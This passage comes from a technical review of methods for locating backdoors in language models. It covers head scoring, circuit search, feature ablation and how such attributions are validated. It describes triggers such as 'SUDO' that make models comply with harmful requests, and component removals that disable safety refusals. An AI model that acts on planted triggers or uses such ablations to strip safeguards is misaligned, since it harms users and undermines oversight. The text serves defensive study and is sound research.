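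In a model trained to block harmful answers, this step and a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.08%. An investigator who removed every unfamiliar direction as a precaution might therefore disable the model's safeguards. To judge whether a change was malicious, the investigator has to know what behaviour it produces and what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

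The earlier version must also be clean. If both versions contain a backdoor and later training leaves it intact, the backdoor cancels out in the subtraction. For example, comparing Hu and colleagues' poisoned models before and after clean post-training would reveal only harmless changes.

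## Tracing backdoors in language models to attention heads, layers and features

Comparing weights shows what training changed, but an investigator has to run the model to find out which parts produce the attacker's behaviour. Most researchers who have traced backdoors in language models already knew the trigger, so they could intervene in the network and check whether the backdoor still worked.

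Their methods rely on a simple property of these models. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. For one token, the total after layer $i$ is

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + \sum_j a_{ij} + m_i$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the output of attention head $j$ and $m_i$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward neurons. Because the outputs add up, an investigator can subtract one head's contribution, or replace it with another, without changing the other heads in that layer.

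### Scoring attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, scored every attention head in two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned copies of each model with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, to plant three backdoors:

- The label backdoor made the model confuse sports news with world news when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded the prompt.
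- The refusal backdoor made the model refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024".
- The jailbreak backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream could tell prompts with a trigger from prompts without one 90% to 100% of the time, from layer 1 onwards. But a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. To find the heads that matter, Yu and colleagues therefore used a form of activation patching:

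1. Run the model on prompts with the trigger and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on clean prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the attacker's reply becomes.
3. Remove the highest-scoring heads together and measure the attack success rate on prompts with the trigger.

The score in step 2 is the head's causal indirect effect:

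$$\mathrm{CIE}_{ij} = P(y' \mid x,\ a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $x$ is a clean prompt, $y'$ is the attacker's reply, $|y'|$ is its length in tokens and $\bar a_{ij}$ is the head's average output on triggered prompts. The exponent turns the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token, so long and short replies are comparable. Yu and colleagues averaged the score over many clean prompts. They used probabilities because the model can compute them for a known reply in one run, while generating the reply takes one run per token.

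A head can score high without being able to set off the backdoor alone. Suppose the attacker's reply has ten tokens and the replacement raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.3. The head scores 0.2, which is very high, but the probability of the whole reply rises only from one in ten billion to about six in a million.

The score also measures whether a head's output pushes the model towards the attacker's reply, not whether the attack would fail without that head. In Llama's refusal backdoor, one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20 percentage points, but removing the top-scoring head left the attack success rate at 100%. The backdoor may have redundant heads, like the redundant trigger units in the invented sign classifier.

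### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Most heads scored close to zero and only a few stood out. Yu and colleagues removed up to 32 of the top-scoring heads (about 3% of the total) at once by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Relative fall with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
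| Llama, refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen, label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 67% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

The abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), the paper's version for the 2026 ICML conference, repeats an earlier version's claim that removing about 3% of the attention heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. The fall is that large in only two of the six settings, both on Llama, and the average fall is 54%.

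One of the two successes is also close to the threshold. The percentages for the label backdoor are all multiples of 1/62, so apparently only 62 test prompts came from the attacked class. If so, the 9.7% is 6 of 62 prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 20%.

Yu and colleagues also did not report what happens when they remove 32 random heads, or how well the model handles ordinary prompts after the removal. Without these controls, damage to the model could look like a successful repair, because a damaged model would often fail to produce the exact refusal or the wrong label. The jailbreak result on Llama is less open to this objection because any reply without a refusal phrase, even gibberish, counted as a successful attack. An attack success rate of 3.5% therefore means that the model was producing refusals again.

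### Adding and subtracting a backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues got a stronger effect from the same heads by using a "backdoor vector", the sum of the top 32 heads' average outputs on prompts with the trigger. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of one layer on clean prompts, or subtracted it there on prompts with the trigger. As a control, they built vectors from random sets of 32 heads. The table gives the attack success rate at the layer where each intervention worked best.

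| Model and backdoor | Trigger present, vector subtracted | Same, random vector | No trigger, vector added | Same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label | 1.6% | 92.3% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Llama, refusal | 4.7% | 89.8% | 66.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, label | 0.0% | 89.7% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen, refusal | 25.0% | 93.4% | 48.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 55.9% | 73.1% | 26.6% | 0.6% |

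The random vectors had little effect, so the chosen heads do contain information about the backdoor. For Llama's refusal backdoor, subtracting the vector left an attack success rate of 4.7%, compared with 69.5% after removing the 32 heads. Other components probably push the residual stream in a similar direction. If so, they sustain the attack without those heads, but subtracting a large enough vector cancels their contributions too.

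However, the vector worked best on Llama in layers 3, 5, 16 and 17. It can include heads from much later layers, such as the one in layer 30, whose output never reaches layer 5 in normal use. The experiment shows that this direction can control the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that these heads supply the signal when a user types the trigger.

The scores don't identify the weights that the attack changed either. LoRA updated all the attention and feed-forward matrices, but the method scored only attention heads. If a backdoor depended mostly on feed-forward neurons, as the refusal backdoors might, the method couldn't find those neurons.

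### Choosing a set of components together

Scoring heads one at a time can miss components that work together. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, searched for a whole set of components at once. It attached an on-off switch to every unit of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, and used gradients to learn which units to switch off.

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in its setting almost never flips it. They therefore gave each unit $u$ an adjustable number $z_u$ and set

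$$m_u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u}}, \qquad \hat m_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model runs with the strict switch $\hat m_u$, but the training procedure computes gradients as if the model used the smooth value $m_u$. This trick is called a straight-through estimator.

The training objective looks for a cleaned model $G_c$ that behaves like the backdoored model $G$ would if the trigger were absent:

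$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G_c(x),\,G(x))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G_c(T(x)),\,G(x))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, $T(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger added, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between ordinary and triggered prompts. A penalty discourages switching off many units. The method uses a separate set of switches to find a small group of units that can produce the backdoor without the rest of the model. The search used 100 examples and requires knowing the trigger.

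| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Attack success rate before | After | After, on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama, mislabelling | 0.14% | 100.0% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 0.08% | 100.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

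The results were weakest for the mislabelling backdoor, whose trigger was a poetic style rather than a fixed phrase. Scores on general tests changed little. For Llama's refusal backdoor, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on school mathematics problems and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a broad knowledge test. On ordinary prompts like those used in fine-tuning, a measure of how closely the answers matched the reference texts fell further, from 80.2 to 72.1.

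The 0.42% is a share of neurons, not of weights or attention heads. Yu and colleagues count every output of every weight matrix as a neuron, including the matrices inside the attention heads. If the switches cover all seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, there are about 1.4 million such neurons, and 0.42% is about 5,800 of them. Each has at least 4,096 incoming weights, so the removed part contains over 23 million weights, which is a small fraction of the model but still far too many to inspect individually.

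### Removing a backdoor and reproducing it

For the same refusal backdoor on Llama, the group of neurons that could produce the attack by itself made up 1.7% of the total, four times as many as the group whose removal stopped it. On Qwen, the first group made up 6.8% of the total and the second 0.18%.

The SafeSeek paper treats the removed neurons and the self-sufficient group as the same "backdoor circuit", but they appear to be mostly different neurons. On Llama, the self-sufficient group made up 1.7% of all neurons, and its overlap with the cleaned model was also 1.70% of all neurons. Nearly all the neurons that could run the backdoor alone were therefore still in the cleaned model, where the backdoor no longer worked, so the removed 0.42% must consist mostly of other neurons. The paper presents the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but the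 overlap could not have been larger than the group itself.

This is possible because stopping a behaviour and reproducing it are different tasks. Removing a car's spark plugs disables it, for example, but spark plugs alone can't move a car. The term "the backdoor circuit" is therefore ambiguous, so an investigator should report whether a set of neurons is necessary for the attack, sufficient for it, or both.

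Yu and colleagues repeated the search over whole attention heads. Removing 3.61% of Llama's heads reduced the refusal backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.6%. In *Backdoor Attribution*, removing a similar share of heads from an older Llama model left a refusal backdoor working 69.5% of the time. The models and triggers differ, but the improvement is consistent with the idea that choosing heads together catches redundant ones.

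Another of their tests shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough without checking the model's ordinary abilities. Without the straight-through estimator, the search removed only 0.10% of the neurons and again cut the attack success rate to 0%. But it also broke the model, reducing accuracy on the mathematics problems to 0% and the knowledge score to 25.9%.

The same method could disable legitimate behaviour. Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the feed-forward neurons from an ordinary Llama model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. Finding a small set of components whose removal switches off a behaviour therefore doesn't show that an attacker planted the behaviour.

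### Feed-forward layers and frozen modules

Lelle's patching results implicated feed-forward matrices, as did an earlier study of a smaller model. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. They poisoned about 3% of the training samples. A separate classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity probability of 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was fairly weak.

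They replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Replacing the feed-forward output in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the attack score from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention output in any of layers 2 to 8 left the score between 0.23 and 0.29. Replacing modules after layer 8 had little effect. Replacing the first feed-forward output lowered the score to zero, but the model no longer wrote coherent text.

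To test whether they had found the mechanism, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the feed-forward blocks in layers 2 and 3 with much simpler ones. Each replacement kept only the two main directions in which the block's activations varied:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sigma_i\,(p_i \cdot h)\,p_i$$

Here $h$ is the input to the block, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two directions, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are adjustable strengths. Replacing both blocks with the averages gave an attack score of 0.12. With the simple replacements, changing only the strengths could raise the score to 0.19 or lower it to 0.07. Putting such replacements into an unpoisoned GPT-2 Medium raised the score from 0.00 to 0.03, and also editing the representation of the trigger words raised it to 0.06. These effects are in the expected direction but small, so the two blocks explain only part of the backdoor.

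Lamparth and Reuel then kept the weights of some modules fixed while fine-tuning the rest of the model on poisoned data.

| Frozen part | Attack score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 2 | 0.14 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 13 | 0.14 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 16 | 0.12 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 22 | 0.12 |
| Word representations and feed-forward blocks in layers 2 and 3 | 0.10 |

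Replacing modules after layer 8 had barely affected the finished backdoor, yet freezing layer 22 during training protected the model as well as freezing layer 2. Replacing modules, a form of ablation, tests which ones the finished backdoor uses, whereas freezing tests how training adapts when some weights can't change. An investigator therefore can't locate a backdoor by finding which layer, if frozen during training, would have weakened it.

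### Language-switching backdoors planted in pre-training

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning. Researchers can study backdoors from pre-training in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers mixed harmless triggers into the training text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

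Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers use the same attention heads that the models normally use to choose a language. They tested models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. To find the trigger heads, they ran each model on English passages followed by a fake Latin phrase as long as the real trigger, and replaced one head's output with its average on passages with the real trigger. A head scored highly if the replacement made the first word of the French or German continuation more likely. To find the language heads, they compared passages in French, German, Italian or Spanish with English ones, all without a trigger.

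They kept the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{n}{20-n}$$

where $n$ is the number of shared heads. Identical sets have an index of 1, and sets with nothing in common have an index of 0. The index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages. That sounds low, but it corresponds to between three and six shared heads out of ten. Two random sets of ten from the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter model would share 0.1 heads on average.

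For a given language, the head that overlapped most also produced similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in that language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of creating new ones.

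The overlap probably looks more surprising than it is because it is compared with random sets. In these models, the heads that matter most for the output tend to be in later layers, so any two behaviours may share more heads than random sets do. Both tests also give high scores to heads that make French or German words more likely. A comparison with the top heads for an unrelated task would show how much of the overlap is specific to language.

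For German, removing the shared heads made the models markedly worse at predicting the continuation than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it made no significant difference in the two larger models, so the shared heads are useful for observing the French backdoor but of little use for removing it. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other ways to produce the language.

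### Following the French trigger through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They measured the model's preference for French by a logit difference $LD$, the average score of a set of French words minus the average score of a set of English ones. They then disrupted the trigger with random noise, restored one component's original output at a time, and calculated how much of the preference came back:

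$$\text{Recovery} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{restored}} - LD_{\text{disrupted}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{disrupted}}}$$

The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the disrupted trigger. A component that raised the difference from −0.9 to −0.7 would have a recovery of 3%.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token's residual stream. No single early head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, and the feed-forward block in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. That block alone recovered about 62% of the effect. An attention layer in the middle, layer 17, recovered 22% on average, but the figure varied so much between prompts that the layer's role is unclear.

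Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the residual stream whether a text is French or English. The probes correctly recognised ordinary French in every layer. But after the trigger, they classified the text as English in most of the middle and later layers, until the last one. Disrupting the last token's residual stream in any of those layers still stopped the switch to French, so those layers must have carried the signal.

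They interpret this as the signal travelling in directions at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. The probe results support a weaker conclusion, that a probe trained to recognise French can miss a signal that will produce French. As Kulumba and colleagues point out, ordinary French sentences didn't share a stable direction in layers 16 to 29, so there was no clear direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The classifiers in *Backdoor Attribution* detected their triggers in almost every layer because Yu and colleagues had trained them on examples with the trigger.

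Disrupting the last token's residual stream is also an imprecise test. The model predicts the next word from that position, so disrupting it in the final layer will almost inevitably change the output. The disruption removes information about the rest of the prompt too, and can make the output incoherent. An investigator could use it to find where in the text the signal is, but not to repair the model.

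The choice of disruption also affects the results. Random noise led to broken text in 6 of 10 cases that Kulumba and colleagues examined, so they repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Most results changed by about 3 percentage points or less, but the recovery from restoring the last token in layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. An investigator who used only noise would have concluded that layer 3 contained almost nothing relevant, because the noise gave the later heads such unusual inputs that they couldn't complete the signal.

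### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and layers are large components that do many things at once, and even single neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these patterns. It is a small network, trained on recorded activations from the model, that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{j} f_j\, d_j$$

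Here $\hat x$ approximates the original activations $x$, $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, $f_j \ge 0$ is the feature's strength and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises using many features at once. For example, an autoencoder might describe the activations at one word as 3 times the pattern for "French text" plus 0.5 times the pattern for "legal language", with thousands of other features at zero. Researchers work out these labels after training by checking when each feature is active.

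Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They first looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text. The translation requests helped to exclude features that simply respond to a change of language. They ranked features by F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are due to the trigger (precision, $P$) with the share of triggers that activate it (recall, $R$):

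$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They then tested whether the features control the behaviour. For ablation, they set the selected features to zero on prompts with the trigger and measured how often the model still switched language. For steering, they added a feature's pattern to the activations on English prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched. Each row of the table gives the results of one autoencoder for one trigger, in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with 100 prompts per test.

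| Trigger | Activations studied | Best F1 | Switches with trigger | Switches after ablation | Switches from steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
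| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the autoencoder had a feature that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream gave control over the backdoor. This fits Kulumba and colleagues' finding that many components contribute to the signal. A single attention or feed-forward output in layer 15 is a small part of the total, while the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have added.

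In the two residual-stream rows, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. It presumably signals that one of the Latin phrases is present, while other information determines which language follows. Antoun and colleagues found such shared features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the larger model, but in none of the 10 they could compare in the smaller one.

The ablation results need a further check because an autoencoder's approximation can suppress a backdoor before anyone removes a feature. With two other residual-stream autoencoders for the French trigger, the approximation alone reduced the switching rate to 0%. Antoun and colleagues counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with all the features in place.

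### High attribution without control

Antoun and colleagues also calculated gradient times activation for each feature to estimate how much it contributed to the preference for French over English. In the last layer of the larger model, three features selected for their response to the French trigger ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. A conventional attribution would have listed them as important parts of the backdoor.

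Changing them had little useful effect. Steering with any of the three produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts, and ablating all three raised the switching rate slightly, from 71% to 77%. The best detector among them was active on 95% of the triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, for an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words such as articles and prepositions.

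Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that has already been determined earlier in the model. They score features by their contribution to the model's preference for French words, so a feature that helps produce French will score highly even if it is unrelated to the trigger. An investigator could reduce this problem by comparing the scores with those on ordinary French text, and by testing high-scoring features in earlier layers, before the output is determined.

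### Looking for the backdoor without the trigger

These methods all use the trigger at some stage, and a backdoored head may look normal until the trigger appears. In Gaperon, the early heads concentrated their attention on the later trigger tokens only when the tokens within each word were in the right order. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the same nine tokens, the pattern disappeared and the effect of every early head dropped to nearly zero. Scanning attention patterns on ordinary prompts therefore probably would not have exposed these heads.

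The order of the whole words mattered much less. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8%. Someone searching for a trigger of this type would need to find the right words but might not need their exact order.

Researchers can also compare attention in the suspect model with attention in a clean one. Lasnier and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baker and Babu-Saheer did this and found differences in the later layers of poisoned Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison does not distinguish the heads that process the trigger from other changes caused by the poisoned training. It also requires a clean reference model.

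An investigator who can guess the behaviour but not the trigger could start from the heads that normally produce that behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues used ordinary text to find Gaperon's language heads, and three to six of the top ten for each language were also trigger heads. They suggest monitoring such heads while the model is in use. A sudden "French" signal during an English conversation would be suspicious, although the user might have asked for a translation. They didn't test how many false alarms this would cause, and the approach doesn't help if nobody suspects the right behaviour.

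Antoun and colleagues came closer to a blind test by training some autoencoders on text with all the triggers removed. In layer 15, steering with features from these autoencoders made the larger model switch to French on 91% of clean prompts and to German on 93%. But the autoencoders' approximations suppressed the backdoors there, so ablation couldn't show whether the triggers worked through those features. In layer 26, ablation reduced the switching rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. The researchers still used prompts with the triggers to choose which features to test. An investigator without a trigger would have found features that control language but couldn't have told which of them belonged to a backdoor.

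In layer 15, ablating German features lowered the switching rate by at most 5 percentage points when triggers made up about 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data, and by up to 92 points when they made up about 1%. The clean separation between detecting and controlling features therefore depends partly on knowing the trigger, and a real investigator may not know it.

### Fine-tuned and pre-trained backdoors

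Removing 0.42% of the neurons (roughly 5,800) stopped a fine-tuned refusal backdoor, while no early head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect of a pre-trained French one. These results don't show that fine-tuned backdoors are more localised than pre-trained ones, because the first figure is a share of the model's neurons and the second is a share of the backdoor's effect. Each of the removed neurons, like each early head, may have only a tiny effect by itself.

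The results vary just as much within each group. Among fine-tuned backdoors, attack success rates after removing 32 heads ranged from 3.5% to 90.6%. In Gaperon, many heads help recognise the French trigger, but a single feed-forward block is mostly responsible for turning the signal into French. How localised a backdoor looks therefore depends on the stage of processing and the method as well as the training.

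Backdoors learned in pre-training may differ somewhat from those added by fine-tuning, because pre-training shapes the backdoor together with everything else the model learns. It also has no limit like the one in *Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek*, which both used LoRA with a rank of 16 and so limited the update to each weight matrix to 16 directions. A compact mechanism in a LoRA model might be due to LoRA rather than to fine-tuning in general. Lamparth and Reuel, who fine-tuned without LoRA, could remove only part of their backdoor by replacing two feed-forward blocks.

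The two Gaperon triggers suggest that the behaviour itself also affects how localised a backdoor is. The developers planted both in pre-training, but removing the shared heads disrupted German and not French in the larger models. German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the models probably had fewer alternative ways to produce it. A fair comparison would require planting the same language switch in a clean model by LoRA, by full fine-tuning and in pre-training, then applying the same interventions to all three. None of these studies did that, so it is still unknown whether the stage of training affects localisation.

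## Testing an attribution against the observed attack

A list of suspected neurons or attention heads is a hypothesis about how the attack works. An investigator who has examples of the attack can test the hypothesis by switching the components off, switching them on without the trigger, checking that nothing else changes, comparing the errors the components cause with the errors people observed, and repeating the procedure on new inputs and newly trained models.

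### Necessity

In the necessity test, the investigator ablates the suspected components and measures the attack success rate again. A large drop indicates that the attack depends on them, but it can be misleading if the ablation damaged the model or if the definition of a successful attack is too narrow. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the attack doesn't depend on them, because redundant neurons can keep an attack going.

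A 2026 replication of *Backdoor Attribution*, the study that scored attention heads in two chat models, shows how much the definition of a successful attack matters. The replicator planted the study's refusal backdoor in the same models, Llama and Qwen, with the reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." As in the original study, the replicator counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained that exact wording.

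By that measure, the results broadly agreed with the original. After 32 heads were removed, the attack success rate on new prompts was 65.2% for Llama (69.5% in the original) and 74.2% for Qwen (90.6% in the original). But 58 of Llama's 256 replies contained a variation such as "We are sorry", which the measure had counted as a failed attack.

The replicator then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify every reply as good, strange, wrong or refused. With all refusals counted, the attack still succeeded on about 99% of Llama's prompts, so head removal was about 1% effective rather than the roughly 30% it had first appeared to be. Head removal did help on Qwen, but less than the original measure suggested, and it also produced more wrong answers.

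For the other repair, subtracting a "backdoor vector" from the residual stream, the replicator used a stricter measure based on good answers:

$$\text{Behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after the repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the backdoor}}$$

The result is 0 if the repaired model answers triggered prompts as well as it should, and 1 if it never gives a good answer to them.

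| Model | Good answers after subtraction | Good answers expected | Fall in exact-sentence ASR | Fall in behavioural ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30.5% | 65.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen | 20.7% | 73.8% | 75% | 28% |

The figures for the two repairs aren't directly comparable. The 1% for head removal includes only refusals, whereas the 46% and 28% include every answer that isn't good, even nonsense caused by the subtraction. An investigator testing necessity should report refusals and other failures separately, because refusals suggest that the backdoor survived, while other failures may only mean that the repair damaged the model.

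The choice of measure also affected which layer looked best. On Llama, subtracting the vector in layer 20 scored best on the exact-sentence measure, but 69.5% of the replies were still a slightly shorter refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it in layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

To validate the judge, Gemini, the replicator labelled 280 replies by hand and disagreed with it on 24. On review, the replicator judged that Gemini had been wrong in 13 of these cases and the hand label in 11, which gives an accuracy of 95.4% for Gemini and 96.1% for the hand labels. The true accuracies could be lower, because the replicator settled their own disagreements with Gemini after reading its reasoning, and assumed that both were right whenever they agreed.

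The replication also covers only one backdoor in two models of about 7 billion parameters, and nobody has formally reviewed it. With 256 prompts, sampling error alone makes the 46% uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction. The fine-tuning data was poor, which may be why even the expected share of good answers was only 66% to 74%. But the main finding for Llama doesn't depend on fine distinctions, because anyone reading the replies can see that the model was still refusing.

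Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that many comparisons of attack success rates rest on unlike or invalid measurements. But the choice of measure doesn't always matter so much. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared two measures of how components affect Llama-3.1-8B on a simple task, one based on the model's internal activations and the other on its output probabilities. The two mostly selected the same top 20 heads and top 200 neurons. Both were continuous, so they would register a small change of wording as a small change, whereas an exact-sentence count would treat it as complete removal of the attack.

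### Sufficiency

To test sufficiency, the investigator activates the suspected components on clean inputs, for example by activation patching, and checks whether the attacker's error appears. If it does, the components can produce the error without the trigger's other effects on the model.

A healthy neuron can pass this test too. Suppose a neuron near the output recognises genuine speed-limit signs. Raising its activation on a stop sign will probably change the network's answer to "speed limit", although the neuron is doing what it learned from correctly labelled photographs. If the backdoor works by exciting this neuron, the neuron will also pass the necessity test, but removing it would make the network misread real speed-limit signs.

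The strength of the activation also matters. If the trigger normally raises a neuron's activation to 2, but the answer changes only when investigators raise it to 6, the experiment doesn't show that the neuron causes the error during the attack. Investigators can avoid this problem by copying activation values from real triggered inputs. They should also report how often the error appears, since a component that produces it on only 20% of clean inputs when activated this way is only part of the explanation.

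Label flipping has no trigger, so the investigator has no triggered activations to copy. They can instead copy the suspected neurons' weights from the poisoned network into a clean one that started training from the same initial weights. If the clean network then makes the attacker's error, those weights are enough to cause it in that network. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret because the rest of the two networks may have developed differently.

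### Specificity

An attribution is specific if removing the components it identifies leaves ordinary behaviour intact, and removing the same number of randomly chosen components doesn't stop the attack.

The replication of *Backdoor Attribution* also tested both models on prompts without a trigger. As the replicator removed more heads, the models began to refuse harmless requests and gave fewer good answers. No number of removed heads lowered the attack success rate without this damage. Qwen's answers got worse from the second head onwards, but the attack success rate did not fall noticeably until four heads had been removed.

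Average accuracy on ordinary inputs can hide this kind of damage, just as it can hide a poisoning attack. In the sign classifier, the investigator should check accuracy on each class separately, particularly the target class. A repair that stops the network from outputting "speed limit" would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but the network would then misclassify every real speed limit sign.

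For the random control, the investigator draws many sets with the same number of components from each layer. If $b$ of $B$ random sets reduce the attack at least as much as the suspected set, the probability of doing so well by chance is about

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 99 random sets matches the suspected one, $p$ is 0.01. With a single random set, $p$ can't be lower than 0.5.

The test must compare the effect of suppressing the suspected neurons with the effect of suppressing random ones. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a claim that a few neurons in language models control false answers. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, they suppressed nine that predicted such answers. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop, and they conclude that random neurons from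 the same layers did not reproduce it. But the accuracy they report for random neurons is 48.2%, more than half the same drop. In a medical version of the model, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while the figure for random neurons was 1.8 points above the baseline. Their significance test compared suppression with no intervention, so it doesn't show that the chosen neurons had a different effect from random ones.

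Random sets are also a weak control, because most neurons have little effect on any one behaviour. A stricter control would use neurons strongly correlated with the suspected ones. Cavus and colleagues propose this but leave it for future work.

### Fit

An attribution can pass the first three tests and still explain errors other than those observed. The fit test checks whether the components account for the observed misclassification of the source class as the target class, under the right trigger if there is one. It is especially useful for label flipping, where the investigator has no trigger to switch on and off.

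*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) describes an attack on a small convolutional network that identifies vehicles from recordings of Melbourne road junctions. About 84% of the 9,600 clips were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck clips to "car" and left the sound unaltered. Averaged over three training runs, the poisoned networks classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks are so rare that misclassifying all of them can lower accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

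Dahme did not examine any neurons, so the test below is an illustration with invented numbers. If an investigator attributes the attack to a set of neurons, those neurons should account for trucks being classified as cars, but not for errors that the changed labels would not be expected to cause, such as buses being classified as cars.

Removing the neurons could mislead in this case, because label flipping may only have weakened neurons that recognise trucks. Instead, the investigator replaces the neurons' weights with those from a network trained from the same starting point on the correct labels. The table compares two candidate sets of neurons.

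| Error | Clean network | Poisoned network | Set A replaced | Set B replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as cars (of 39) | 4 | 37 | 8 | 8 |
| Trucks classified as buses (of 39) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Buses classified as cars (of 39) | 12 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
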